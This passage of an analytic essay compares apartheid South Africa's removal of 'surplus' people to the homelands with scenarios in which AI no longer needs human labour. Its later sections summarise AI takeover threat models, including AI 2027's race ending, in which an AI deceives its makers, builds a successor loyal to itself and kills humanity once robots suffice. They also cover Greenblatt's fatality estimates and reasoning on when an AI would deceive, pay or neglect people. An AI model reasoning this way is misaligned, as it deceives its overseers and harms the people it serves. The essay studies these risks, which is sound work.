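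The government also stopped employers from hiring people they wanted. The planning law of 1967 required factory owners in controlled areas to get a minister's approval before taking on more Black workers, and officials could refuse to zone new industrial land. In 1969 the minister of labour claimed that the land controls had already kept 220,000 jobs for Black workers out of the big cities. He was defending his own policy and had reason to choose a large number, so the record of refused applications is better evidence. Between 1968 and 1980 officials turned down requests covering 115,000 jobs, and employers moved very few of those jobs to the homelands. At least some of the people officials called surplus had no work because the law had stopped employers from hiring them.

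### How many people had no work

Nobody knew how many people were unemployed. Hemson gives an estimate from the early 1970s of 1,288,269 unemployed Africans, which is far more exact than anyone could have justified. Tomlinson and Hyslop put unemployment in Ciskei at 35 per cent around 1980. They also report that only about 28 per cent of people entering the labour market in the homelands found formal jobs there, mostly with the government.

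Part of the difficulty was deciding whom to count. A miner resting at home between contracts had no job that month but expected one the next. A woman in a resettlement township might want work badly but never look for it, because there was none nearby and the pass laws kept her out of the city. Another woman might be working in Johannesburg without papers and appear in no record. A family with an acre of maize was in some sense employed, although the acre could not feed them. A count of the unemployed is too low if it leaves out people who have given up looking for work, but too high if it includes everyone without a registered job.

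The estimates can therefore support the claim that unemployment was very high in the homelands, but they are too weak to show how much of it came from each of three causes: tractors and machinery, population growth, and laws that kept people away from the jobs.

### Who had to move

The National Party held that Africans were in white areas only to work and could have no permanent right to live there, according to *A Survey of Race Relations, 1967*. The best-known official statement of this policy is General Circular 25 of 1967, from the Department of Bantu Administration and Development, which ran the homelands and influx control. In it, the department said it expected Africans to leave for a homeland once they were no longer fit for work or employers no longer needed them.

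Cosmas Desmond, a Catholic priest who travelled to the resettlement sites, summarised the instructions to officials in his book *The Discarded People*. Aitchison (2012) reprints part of his summary in *The Discarded People by Cosmas Desmond (1971)*. The "superfluous" Africans included old people, widows, women with dependent children and anyone unfit for work. They also included doctors, lawyers and traders who were "not essential for serving their compatriots in the European areas". Black doctors were plainly useful, so officials were judging people by whether white South Africa needed them, and needed them in white areas.

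The same instructions dealt with how these people would live. They could keep any pension they had. A widow or mother who was fit to work but had no income would get either a job or food rations. The department disliked rations on principle, and told officials to find her work "no matter of how inferior a nature", such as sweeping streets, weeding pavements or cleaning cemeteries. Her cash wage could not exceed R5 a month, about £3 at the time. The department accepted that it had to keep her alive, but it wanted to spend as little as possible and get some work from her in return.

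Between 1960 and 1980 the state moved an estimated 2.5 million people into new settlements in the homelands or on their edges. The estimate is from the Surplus People Project, a group of researchers who documented the removals in the early 1980s. Tomlinson and Hyslop explain that the project's better-known total, about 3.5 million, counts relocations of every kind. It includes people whom the state moved within towns under racial zoning, including people it classed as Coloured or Indian, and it counts someone twice if the state moved them twice.

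Simkins estimates that the homelands' population grew from 4.7 million in 1960 to 11.3 million in 1980. Births account for some of the growth, but the homelands' share of the African population also rose, from 36 to 46 per cent of men and from 43 to 56 per cent of women. The gap between men and women fits a policy that let a man stay in town while he had a contract but sent his wife away.

Most of those who moved from white South Africa came from farms, often only a short distance away. Many left before the farmer could evict them. Police collected others from the towns, sometimes at gunpoint, and put them on government trucks without telling them where they were going. The first arrivals at the settlements found one-roomed huts and no clinic, running water or sanitation. Households with a son or husband sending money did better than those living on rations and casual work. Later, once some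 settlements had schools, younger adults moved there from the farms by choice, partly to have a house away from their parents.

Qwaqwa, the tiny homeland of the Southern Sotho, grew faster than anywhere else, from 24,000 residents in 1970 to about 400,000 in 1982. In *Ethnic Nationalism and Structural Unemployment*, Colin Murray, the anthropologist who had studied households in Lesotho, guessed that about 60 per cent of the newcomers had come from white-owned farms and the rest from towns. The government said it had helped to resettle 56,229 people there by mid-1976, so most had probably moved without its help.

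Families had several reasons to move to Qwaqwa. Some farmers would no longer house a family whose sons had gone to the mines, and mine wages had risen enough for a household to live on a son's contract if it had somewhere to stay. Qwaqwa's politicians controlled the housing plots, permits and jobs that residents needed, so they campaigned for the Southern Sotho to come "home". Murray accused these leaders of helping to create the poverty, but he also wrote that a shack in Qwaqwa, with no fields and hardly any work nearby, was the first secure home most of these families had known.

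Other Southern Sotho people settled without permission at Kromdraai, on land that belonged to Bophuthatswana, the homeland for the Tswana. About 38,000 lived there by 1978. Bophuthatswana's police treated them as illegal foreigners and arrested 301 people in one raid that April. By the end of 1979 nothing of Kromdraai was left standing. The South African government had meanwhile laid out a new settlement nearby, Onverwacht. The site was bare grassland in May 1979, and more than 100,000 people lived there within about two years. Residents called it Botshabelo, "place of refuge".

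A man in Onverwacht who was looking for work in 1980 told Murray that he could pay the bus fare to Bloemfontein and, with luck, find an employer who would take him. But when he went to the pass office to register the job, the officials usually sent him back to Onverwacht to wait for a requisition.

### Dimbaza

Dimbaza, in Ciskei, was the resettlement camp that became known abroad. The first trucks arrived in November 1967. By March 1969, according to the minister responsible, 2,897 people lived there, 2,041 of them children. Many had come from towns in the Cape such as Worcester, Wellington, Knysna and Beaufort West, after officials there withdrew their permission to stay. Women headed more than half the households. The government also sent former political prisoners to Dimbaza to isolate them.

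Families lived in wooden huts about five metres square, with tin roofs and no floors or ceilings, and most of them could not afford the rent. The place had almost 10,000 people by 1972, the year it got a clinic. David Russell, a clergyman who worked in the area, said he had "never seen such concentrated and depressed poverty". Anyone who needed welfare depended on the local magistrate to grant it.

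Many children died in camps like this one. Evans lists the causes as malnutrition, dirty water, poor sanitation and the absence of health care. Planners could have foreseen all of these. Tomlinson and Hyslop cite an infant death rate of 13 per cent across the homelands, about half the rate in the CIA handbook. They also cite a journalist's report that in some relocation sites half of all infants died.

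Ministers knew about the conditions. Piet Koornhof, a deputy minister, toured the camps in September 1971 and said that something had to be done soon. He promised that the government would stop setting up places like Dimbaza for widows and old people and would settle them in properly planned townships, near work where possible. Hemson doubted that Koornhof could keep this promise while farmers kept evicting tenants and officials kept expelling people from towns. Onverwacht, eight years later, suggests that Hemson was right.

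In 1974 South African and British film-makers released *Last Grave at Dimbaza*. They had filmed secretly, because the law restricted what anyone could photograph, and smuggled the footage to England. The documentary ends in Dimbaza's cemetery for children. Few people outside South Africa had known much about the removals, and the film brought widespread condemnation.

Some people in the camps preferred them to the white farms they had come from. Desmond noticed this among a few residents of Dimbaza in 1969. In an earlier study of farm dwellers, Evans (2013) quotes people in Sada who told researchers in 1980, "We are no longer threatened with evictions by farmers." These people had lived under farmers who could evict them at any time, so they had a reason for relief that a family whom officials had expelled from a house in Worcester did not have.

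### Factories in the homelands

The government responded to unemployment in the homelands by paying companies to open factories there. From 1968 it let outside companies into the homelands as well as the border areas, though they could not own land or buildings in the homelands. It improved the incentives in the 1970s. In Dimbaza it offered rebates on power and water and paid part of the wage bill, and companies set up there to make textiles, clothing, metal goods and chemicals. Hirsch (1984), in *Bantustan Industrialisation*, points to other attractions for employers: wages were much lower than in the cities, several homelands banned trade unions, and some did not enforce factory regulations.

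The government's incentives created few jobs. The Tomlinson Commission thought in the 1950s that the homelands would need 20,000 new manufacturing jobs a year. The economist Trevor Bell credited the border-area policy with only about 11,500 in the decade to 1970. Border factories employed many more people, but presumably most of them would have had jobs without the policy. Between 1970 and 1978 the incentives produced another 34,900 jobs, about a fifth of the commission's target for those years. The policy cost taxpayers about R740 million in investments and subsidies during the 1970s, not counting roads and power lines. One critic calculated that the same money would have created two to five times as many jobs in the cities.

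Bringing factories to the homelands was a poor way to employ as many people as possible, and Hirsch found it hard to believe that the development agencies saw factories as an answer to homeland unemployment at all. The policy makes more sense as a way to keep people out of the cities, because each job in Dimbaza gave a family some reason to stay there. Dimbaza also gave the companies that came cheap labour, only a few years after the state had begun using it to get rid of people it did not need.

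### Reserve army or surplus population

Writers at the time disagreed about whether people like these were still useful to employers. Lacey argued that they were, calling the unemployed of the homelands "an integral part of the workforce" and a reserve army that the state was organising district by district for particular employers. Her evidence is mostly about recruitment: the mines' labour reservoir in Transkei, the districts where only farmers could recruit, and the settlements within reach of the cities.

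The largest of these settlements was Winterveld, on the edge of Bophuthatswana near Pretoria, with more than half a million people. In most families at least one person commuted to work in the white cities. Neither the South African government nor Bophuthatswana's accepted responsibility for their schools, health or housing, so nearby employers and taxpayers paid very little towards the workers' upkeep. In Wolpe's terms, families with no land to farm now provided the subsidy.

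Tomlinson and Hyslop saw the homelands mainly as "social sinks" for people whom the economy did not need. In their view, the purpose of the policy had shifted from making labour cheap to controlling people. Poor people scattered across the countryside threatened white rule less than they would have in a city, where they might join a union or a revolt. In 1958 a government commission had made much the same case for moving industry out of the cities, warning that Africans who had broken away from "tribal relationships" fell prey to "political subversion".

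Much of the evidence fits both views. A mine recruiter said he used to drive all over the countryside giving parties to attract men, and now "must just sit back and wait for them to come in". His account fits the idea of a reserve army, since he could now hire men with little effort. But once a few hundred men are waiting at the gate, the employer can already replace anyone who complains, and another thousand hardly improve his position. So as unemployment rises, the argument that the unemployed are useful to employers applies to a smaller share of them.

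A reserve army should also hold wages down, and it probably did on the farms near resettlement areas, since casual workers there earned between 50 cents and R1 a day. But pay on the mines went up after 1973 while unemployment was rising. The mines needed South Africans who would accept underground work, and being unemployed did not make men willing to do it. Recruiters found men ready to accept longer contracts only later, when other work had disappeared.

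The two views are also based on different groups of people. Lacey's evidence is largely about men and women who could work, at least for a season. Officials never expected to hire the sick, elderly or disabled people they sent away, and "surplus" accurately describes how the state saw them. Children are harder to classify. The state considered a ten-year-old in Dimbaza in 1969 superfluous, but by 1980 the same person could have been working in one of the new factories there.

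The chance of finding work also depended on location. A family in Winterveld had a good chance of finding someone a job in Pretoria, while one in a remote part of Ciskei might see a farmer's truck come for workers twice a year. Lacey found that the poorest districts received the fewest requisitions, and some received none. That is difficult to reconcile with her claim that the homelands' unemployed were not a marginal group. It seems more accurate to say that the homelands held both a reserve army and a surplus population, and that employers and officials could move people from one to the other. Malawi's decision made Transkei's men much more valuable to the mines within a few years.

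### What the government did with people it did not need

The removals support the political-control account better than the cheap-labour account. A government that only wanted labour would have had little reason to expel old people from the towns. Officials also stepped up the removals from the towns while employers were asking for more workers, which fits poorly with any simple account in which machines replaced people and the state then expelled them.

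The government also kept paying for the homelands after many of their people had no jobs. In 1984–85 it budgeted more than R2 billion for their administrations, land purchases, relocation and development. Tomlinson and Hyslop noted that the department responsible reported on relocation in the "Constitutional Services" chapter of its annual report. Most people in the homelands still stayed poor. In Transkei, 85 per cent of rural households had incomes below a low estimate of what they needed to live.

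The government removed people it did not need, confined them, and spent too little on them. Some died as a result, many of them small children, in places where ministers had seen the conditions for themselves. The government did not set out to exterminate them. Pensions continued, rations arrived in some places, and a clinic eventually opened in Dimbaza. This restraint had several causes. The government wanted other countries to recognise the homelands, it feared revolt, and many of the people it had removed were the families of workers it still relied on.

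The last of these reasons limits how far the case applies to AI. If AI systems and robots could do all the work, a government might need neither the people it was supporting nor their children. South Africa's rulers were never in that position. Farmers still sent trucks to the resettlement camps to collect workers at harvest, and a widow whom officials had sent to Dimbaza might have a son working in the mines.

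## The view that AI would need people only until robots can replace them

South Africa's rulers always needed the work of some of the people they had confined. Some AI researchers worry that a powerful misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, could stop needing anyone's work, perhaps within a few years of gaining control. Such a system might plan, persuade and do research better than any person while it still had few machines that could mend a power line or dig copper. It would then have a practical reason to keep people alive and working, but that reason would weaken as it built more robots.

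The argument starts from the physical work that software depends on. People run the power stations, replace broken parts and make the replacements. An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity. "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI [transformative AI]," according to AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely even if every human died suddenly (*Self-sufficient AI*, 2026). Robots would have to maintain the power supply, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and put up the buildings that house them. A misaligned AI would need all of this before it could kill everyone without destroying itself. But Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take control of the world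 earlier, and keep it while people still did essential physical jobs. The scenario is about this transition period, when AI can do most mental work but still needs people for physical work.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The most detailed account is *AI 2027*, a fictional history of the next few years that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) offered as their best guess. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, an American company finds signs that its most advanced AI is working against it. Training has rewarded the system for getting results, so it now puts gaining knowledge and power ahead of following its instructions. A Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and the company's oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system. The AI then designs a successor that is loyal to it rather than to the company.

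In *AI 2027*, the successor AI could try to seize power by the end of 2027, but people could probably still switch it off, so it "mostly follows the rules". According to a footnote, it waits because people still lead in physical capabilities and control nuclear weapons, while a delay of a few years would lose it only a tiny part of what it hopes to gain from space.

In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones, where the AI plans new factories. People who have lost their jobs elsewhere move there for "eye-popping salaries". The AI directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of construction. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month. The new robot economy grows faster because it can also buy what it needs from the human economy.

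In the scenario *AI 2027* describes, people know by late 2029 that they are obsolete. A few still sell things the robot economy can use, such as old equipment for scrap. The rest pretend to do their jobs or live on a luxurious basic income. Most diseases have cures and poverty has ended. The AI is already strong enough to overpower everyone, but it waits because more power will make success more certain. In 2030 the robots run out of room everywhere except where people live. They build around those areas for about three months, and then the AI kills everyone. In its short summary, *AI 2027* places the killing "once a sufficient number of robots have been built".

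In this story, the AI gets people to work by paying high wages, without threats, and after that it keeps the peace with welfare. It does not hate people. Kokotajlo argued in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction because it could pursue its goals better without us.

In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In 2026 their research group, the AI Futures Project, moved one of Kokotajlo's median forecasts from late 2029 to mid-2028. That forecast is for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The earlier date would bring the transition period closer, but it gives little indication of how long the period would last.

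Other critics doubt the last step. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the story gives extraordinary powers to only one side. He argues that people with AI of their own could defend themselves, so extinction is far less certain than the story makes it. He wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them. In the forum discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. If he is right, people's own AIs would not protect them. So the two disagree mostly about how hard it is to make AI trustworthy, and much less about robots.

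### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a different story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, an epidemic in the story kills a tenth of the world's population in six months. The shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation, and factories start building humanoid robots to replace the dead, with more robots appearing as more people die.

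In this story, the AI gains from some people's deaths even while it still needs many others, because the jobs they leave unfilled make people accept robots sooner. If that is plausible, an AI's dependence on human work protects a workforce of a certain size, but not any particular person in it.

In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the story "isn't a prediction", and that the outcome is easier to predict than the path because many paths lead to it. A reviewer at Lawfare replied that the outcome is also unproven, because it depends on how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. The rest of this section is about what the AI would have reason to do if it did take over.

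### While AI cannot do without people

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests measuring how much machines depend on people by asking what would happen to an industry's output if all its human workers vanished. Farm output would fall to nothing, because today's tractors and harvesters would stand idle. She calls machines "adequate" once they could produce something by themselves. They reach "parity" when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people. They reach "supremacy" when output would rise without people, as in chess, where a human partner now makes the computer play worse.

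For an AI's survival, the industry that matters is the one that makes and powers AI, from mines to data centres. People are indispensable until the machines in that industry are adequate, useful at the margin from then until supremacy, and unnecessary afterwards. An AI that cared nothing for people would still have reason to leave them alive as long as:

value of their work + risk of attacking them > cost of their upkeep + threat they pose

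Supporting people would take land and energy that the AI could use for something else. People would also be a threat to the AI, because they might shut it down or build a rival to it.

Until robots can replace people, the AI cannot survive without their work, but it can usually do without any one person. Suppose a power station needs 100 operators and 1,000 people nearby could do the job. The AI can replace one person who refuses, but the station stops if they all refuse. These people have leverage, the power to win concessions by withholding something the other side needs, only if they can act together.

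At this stage the AI would gain little by forcing people to work. It has few robots, so the guards would also have to be people, and it would have to win them over by other means. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems going takes tens of millions of people. They work in many countries, and most of them don't know they are part of such a system. Forcing them all to work would be far harder than letting them keep earning their wages.

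An AI that controls companies can easily pay people in the ordinary way. Deception may be even more useful to it, because people who think they are working for a normal business, or for their country, have no reason to strike against the AI. Gregory Stock, a writer interviewed in Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, thinks people already serve technology so willingly that an AI would not need to enslave them.

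Neglect is dangerous for the AI when it affects the workers it needs or anyone they depend on. A chip factory needs engineers, and the engineers need food, hospitals and schools. Neglecting a region that supplies the AI with nothing would be less dangerous for it, provided that the people it needs don't notice or mind.

This protection could end before the AI is self-sufficient. jimrandomh, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, points out that an AI could attack before it has its own chip factories, as long as it is confident that it can build them later. Existing chips would keep working, and power stations could go without new fuel for a long time if data centres were the only customers left. The AI would weigh the risk of a breakdown against the risk that people would kill it, or release a different AI, while it waited.

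AI would also depend on people at the time when they are best able to resist it. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that a weaker AI is more likely to kill a large share of humanity while taking over, because it would otherwise find it harder to be sure of winning. He also thinks that sparing people might help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period. An AI short of robots would have reasons both to kill people and to spare them.

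### When people are useful but no longer essential

Once robots can keep the system going, losing every human worker would slow the AI down without destroying it. People would still be useful to it for jobs that robots do badly. They might be specialists, or unskilled people who wear head cameras and follow the AI's instructions through earpieces. Cotra raises this possibility in her debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who thinks such a society could exist in theory but hopes that people would refuse to tolerate it.

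An AI that needs tens of millions of people has to keep whole societies running, but if it needs only thousands or hundreds, Cotra says, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" could be enough. Lee expects the number of people needed to stay much higher, because many of the remaining jobs are in scattered places. If a mine in Chile needs a person for one task in a hundred, that person has to be in Chile.

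As the AI needs fewer workers, paying them becomes cheaper. Coercing them also becomes more practical, since there are fewer to watch and robots can do the watching. A few technicians might become very rich while most other people had nothing to sell. The AI would no longer want everyone else's labour, but it would still gain from deceiving them, mainly to prevent resistance. The basic income in *AI 2027* serves this purpose, since each peaceful week makes people trust the AI more.

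An AI has more reason to neglect people once some of them stop being useful, even if people as a whole still add more than they use. Suppose that people add 10 units a year to what the AI's factories produce and use up 4 units in food, land and energy. An AI interested only in output gains 6 units by keeping them all. But if half of them do all the useful work and the other half use up 2 of the 4 units, it would gain 8 by keeping only the workers, so usefulness no longer protects the other half.

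Similarly, under South Africa's migrant labour system, employers limited upkeep to what the work required, and people who could not work were the first to lose protection.

An AI that valued only output might have even less reason to support children than South African employers did. Those employers expected to need another generation of workers, so somebody had to raise it. An AI that expected to have enough robots in five years would have no use for a child who could start work in fifteen. It might still feed the child because the mother would otherwise stop working. The child would be safe for as long as the AI needed the mother, or someone else who would object to the child going hungry.

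*AI 2027* does not fit the first of these points. Its AI lets people without jobs live in luxury because it wants their trust and the robot economy can easily provide this. The comparison with migrant labour fits a poorer or more coercive AI that has to choose between feeding people and building machines.

### When people add nothing

Once the AI is supreme, people's work is worth less than the effort of organising it. The AI then has no reason to force people to work or to pay them for it, although payments might still keep them quiet. Deception is useful only until the AI can defeat any resistance, after which people's beliefs no longer matter to it.

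An AI that no longer needed people's work would still have to weigh the risk of attacking them against their upkeep and the threat they pose. Both the risk and the threat would shrink as the AI grew stronger. An AI powerful enough to kill everyone without risk to itself may also be powerful enough to ignore them, so people's uselessness alone does not give it a reason to kill them. In *AI 2027*, the AI kills people for land.

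Neglect by an AI whose industry was growing fast could be just as deadly. If the AI covered farmland with solar panels or heated the oceans with its factories, people would die even if it never decided to kill them. Greenblatt thinks this would happen to everyone if the AI had effectively all power, did not care about people at all and had no outside incentive to spare them. People could survive neglect only if the AI expanded slowly, or mostly off Earth, and left them enough land, clean air and water to support themselves.

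### Which ending is likely

To kill people deliberately, the AI would have to be able to do it and to want something that living people stood in the way of, such as land or safety. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an earlier contribution to the debate, asks "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" and also mentions the danger that survivors would create other AIs.

Confining people makes sense for an AI if they are still a threat but it has some reason to keep them alive. Until robots can replace them, that reason could be their work. After that, the AI would have to value their lives at least a little, since it would otherwise gain nothing from guarding people it could kill. Greenblatt imagines an AI that ruins the Earth's environment but keeps people alive in a shelter.

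An AI would deliberately keep people alive only if it cared about them at least slightly, or was dealing with someone else who did. Greenblatt thinks a very slight concern could be enough, because keeping people alive would use so little of such an AI's resources. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an AI that chose to keep humanity could in principle do it extremely well, within whatever resources it set aside. People would have no say in how much that was.

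Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI took over, about half of the people then alive would die, on average, and there would be about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He counts some other fates as death, such as altering people's minds so much without their consent that they become different people. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

Industrial expansion is the largest cause in his estimate. He gives it a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone, and a further 10 per cent chance of killing a large share of humanity. If people survived that, he thinks the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of them on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. An active wish to kill people, or to do something equally bad to them, adds a 4 per cent chance of extinction. Together these give a roughly 25 per cent chance of extinction. In the other 75 per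 cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds about 26 points and brings the expected death toll to about half of humanity.

Most of this depends on how likely a misaligned AI is to have at least a small motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt puts the chance at about 85 per cent. A reader who commented on his notes accepted the structure of the argument but could not go above 10 to 15 per cent, and at that figure industrial expansion would kill everyone in most cases. Nobody has evidence from a superhuman AI that could settle which figure is closer, so the 50 per cent is best read as a summary of Greenblatt's assumptions.

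People's usefulness as workers plays only a small part in these estimates, as one possible reason for an AI to keep human allies for a while. An AI's need for workers may therefore affect when people die more than whether they do. Once the robots are ready, the outcome depends on the AI's goals and on whether anyone can still stop it.

### What good treatment would tell people

High wages, new medicines and a generous basic income during the transition period would be only weak evidence that an AI was trustworthy, because a misaligned AI that needed people, or feared them, would have good reason to provide the same things. Suppose an observer thinks an AI is equally likely to be trustworthy or misaligned, and that a trustworthy AI would treat people well in 99 cases out of 100 and a patient misaligned one in 95. After seeing years of good treatment, the observer should put the chance that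 the AI is trustworthy at only about 51 per cent.

Good behaviour over a long period is stronger evidence if many misaligned AIs would be impatient or clumsy. If only half of them managed to behave well for that long, seeing this would raise the figure to 66 per cent. But Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI would have less to gain from a takeover and more reason to accept a deal with people, so good behaviour would rule out some misaligned AIs, but perhaps not the most dangerous ones.

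In *AI 2027*, how the AI treats people it does not need would also fail as a test, because the unemployed live in luxury for as long as the AI wants everyone's trust. The useful warnings in that story come earlier, when researchers examine the system's internal workings and find that it thinks about deception and takeover far more often than its work requires. They report this while people can still shut the system down, but the evidence is circumstantial, and the committee decides to carry on.

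## The view that states and companies would stop investing in people they do not need

The warning signs in *AI 2027* would help only against an AI that was working against its makers. Other writers think most people could lose out even if people still owned and directed the AI systems and each system did roughly what its owner asked, because owners and governments would have much less practical reason to look after everyone else.

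States have educated their people, cared for their health and listened to them partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, generates the revenue and provides the armed force, that reason weakens. Schools, clinics and elections would then depend on rulers' other reasons for keeping them.

### How institutions depend on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of this view. Jan Kulveit is an AI researcher at Charles University in Prague. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture.

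According to Kulveit and colleagues, people keep these three systems roughly serving their interests in two ways. They vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. They also do the work and the thinking that the systems depend on, so a system that treats people too badly eventually fails. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second, unplanned protection matters more. It is easy to overlook because people have always had it.

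In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. People mostly earn money by producing things for one another, and what they buy with it determines what companies produce next. If AI does the work, the income goes to whoever owns the AI, and most people's spending has less influence on what companies produce. Strikes also achieve little, because employers can run more copies of a program.

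Companies would find it hard to avoid replacing people with AI. A company that has people check every decision would lose business to a faster one that doesn't. Employers also have to pay social security contributions and meet safety rules for human workers, but have few such obligations for AI. Once people expect a job to disappear, they stop training for it, which makes them easier to replace. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an earlier stage, in which people compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster, their work could drift away from human values even while people still hold every job.

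Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to include beliefs and customs as well as art. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them. A recipe or a way of settling disputes spread because it helped those who used it, and a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This check on harmful ideas weakens once AI systems also write, recommend and read. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and some of those models now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. This is weak evidence for such a large claim, since Sydney also spread because people found it fascinating.

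The state depends on people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve as police and soldiers. A government can do only so much harm to the population it recruits from, and an officer can refuse an order. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both limits, and might let a government stop a protest before it started. AI could also draft and interpret laws so complex that citizens would need AI to understand them.

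### How each loss speeds up the others

Voters can regulate companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can influence voters and the state just as easily, so the three systems may not correct one another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape law and public attitudes. AI companies that grew rich by replacing workers could lobby against limits on replacing more of them.

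Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would be a sensible remedy and would prevent hunger, but it could create another problem. People would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes and could threaten to stop the payments.

All of this could happen without a conspiracy, because companies want profits, states fear falling behind their rivals, and some people who are attached to an AI companion want others to accept such relationships.

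Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. If people's combined income doubled while the economy grew twentyfold, their share would fall to a tenth of what it was. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI companies might outbid them for land and energy, making food and housing unaffordable while entertainment cost almost nothing. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

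The argument for relative disempowerment is stronger than the one for absolute disempowerment. If wages fall towards zero as a share of income, people's economic influence falls too, unless they own the machines or a government redistributes the income. Absolute disempowerment also requires governments to let their citizens be priced out of food and shelter, so it depends much more on politics.

### The intelligence curse

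*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. A rentier state lives on income such as oil revenue, so it depends little on taxing its people's work. Drago and Laine think many such states therefore neglect their people, though oil states differ widely. They call the same effect the intelligence curse when AI causes it.

They argue that states and companies look after people for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. In their view, AI removes the first reason and may weaken the second. They expect large companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then to cut jobs level by level up to the executives, though they say a company with no people is their most speculative prediction.

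Drago and Laine think the curse could be worse with AI than with oil. A ruler who expects the oil to run out has some reason to train people for other work, but AI won't run out. Oil states also still need people as soldiers and officials, but AI might replace them. Drago and Laine expect that most parents would still want human teachers, but that those who control the money would have no incentive to fund schools.

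They suggest watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's state revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. But Norwegians live very well, so a high share of revenue from such sources would show that a government depended less on people's work, not how it treated them.

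### A government budget

An invented example shows how the incentive changes. A country produces 100 a year, of which 60 goes to workers as wages and 40 to the owners of capital. The government taxes all income at 30 per cent, so it raises 30. It spends 5 on schools and health care, and without that spending wages would be 40. The spending therefore adds 20 to wages, and the tax on those wages is 6, so the government gains 1.

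Suppose AI doubles output to 200 and does most of the work, so that wages fall to 15. Schools and health care still account for a third of wages, but that is now only 5, and the tax on it is 1.5. In the last column of the table, output has tripled and nobody earns a wage.

| | Today | Mostly automated | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| Income from AI and other capital | 40 | 185 | 300 |
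| Total tax at 30 per cent | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Extra tax from spending 5 on schools and health | 6 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Gain or loss on that spending | +1 | −3.5 | −5 |

Spending 5 on power lines for data centres might raise income from AI by 20 and government revenue by 6. A finance minister who cared only about revenue would move the money to power lines.

The government in this example loses a financial motive to fund schools and health care, but it can also afford them more easily. Their share of the budget falls from a sixth today to about an eighteenth under full automation.

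That assumes the government can keep taxing AI at 30 per cent. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) notes that multinational companies already avoid tax by moving digital assets to low-tax countries. In the middle column, if the government could collect only 5 per cent on capital, its revenue would be about 14, less than half of today's, even though the country would be twice as rich.

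Higher taxes on wages could not make up the difference. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of GDP:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much taxable labour shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5 and labour receives 60 per cent of income, the maximum revenue is about 46 per cent of GDP. If labour's share falls to 10 per cent, the maximum is below 10 per cent of GDP, whatever the tax rate.

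### Would votes be enough?

In a democracy, people who lost their jobs would still have their votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, answers part of the worry about disempowerment by saying that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. In the middle column of the table, a majority could order the government to spend 5 on schools, leaving 55 for everything else.

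*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how that power could come to exist only in name. Officials come to see public deliberation as slow and expensive, so they leave more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions. Kulveit and colleagues similarly imagine politicians asking AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Voters would still elect the politicians, but the politicians would decide very little themselves.

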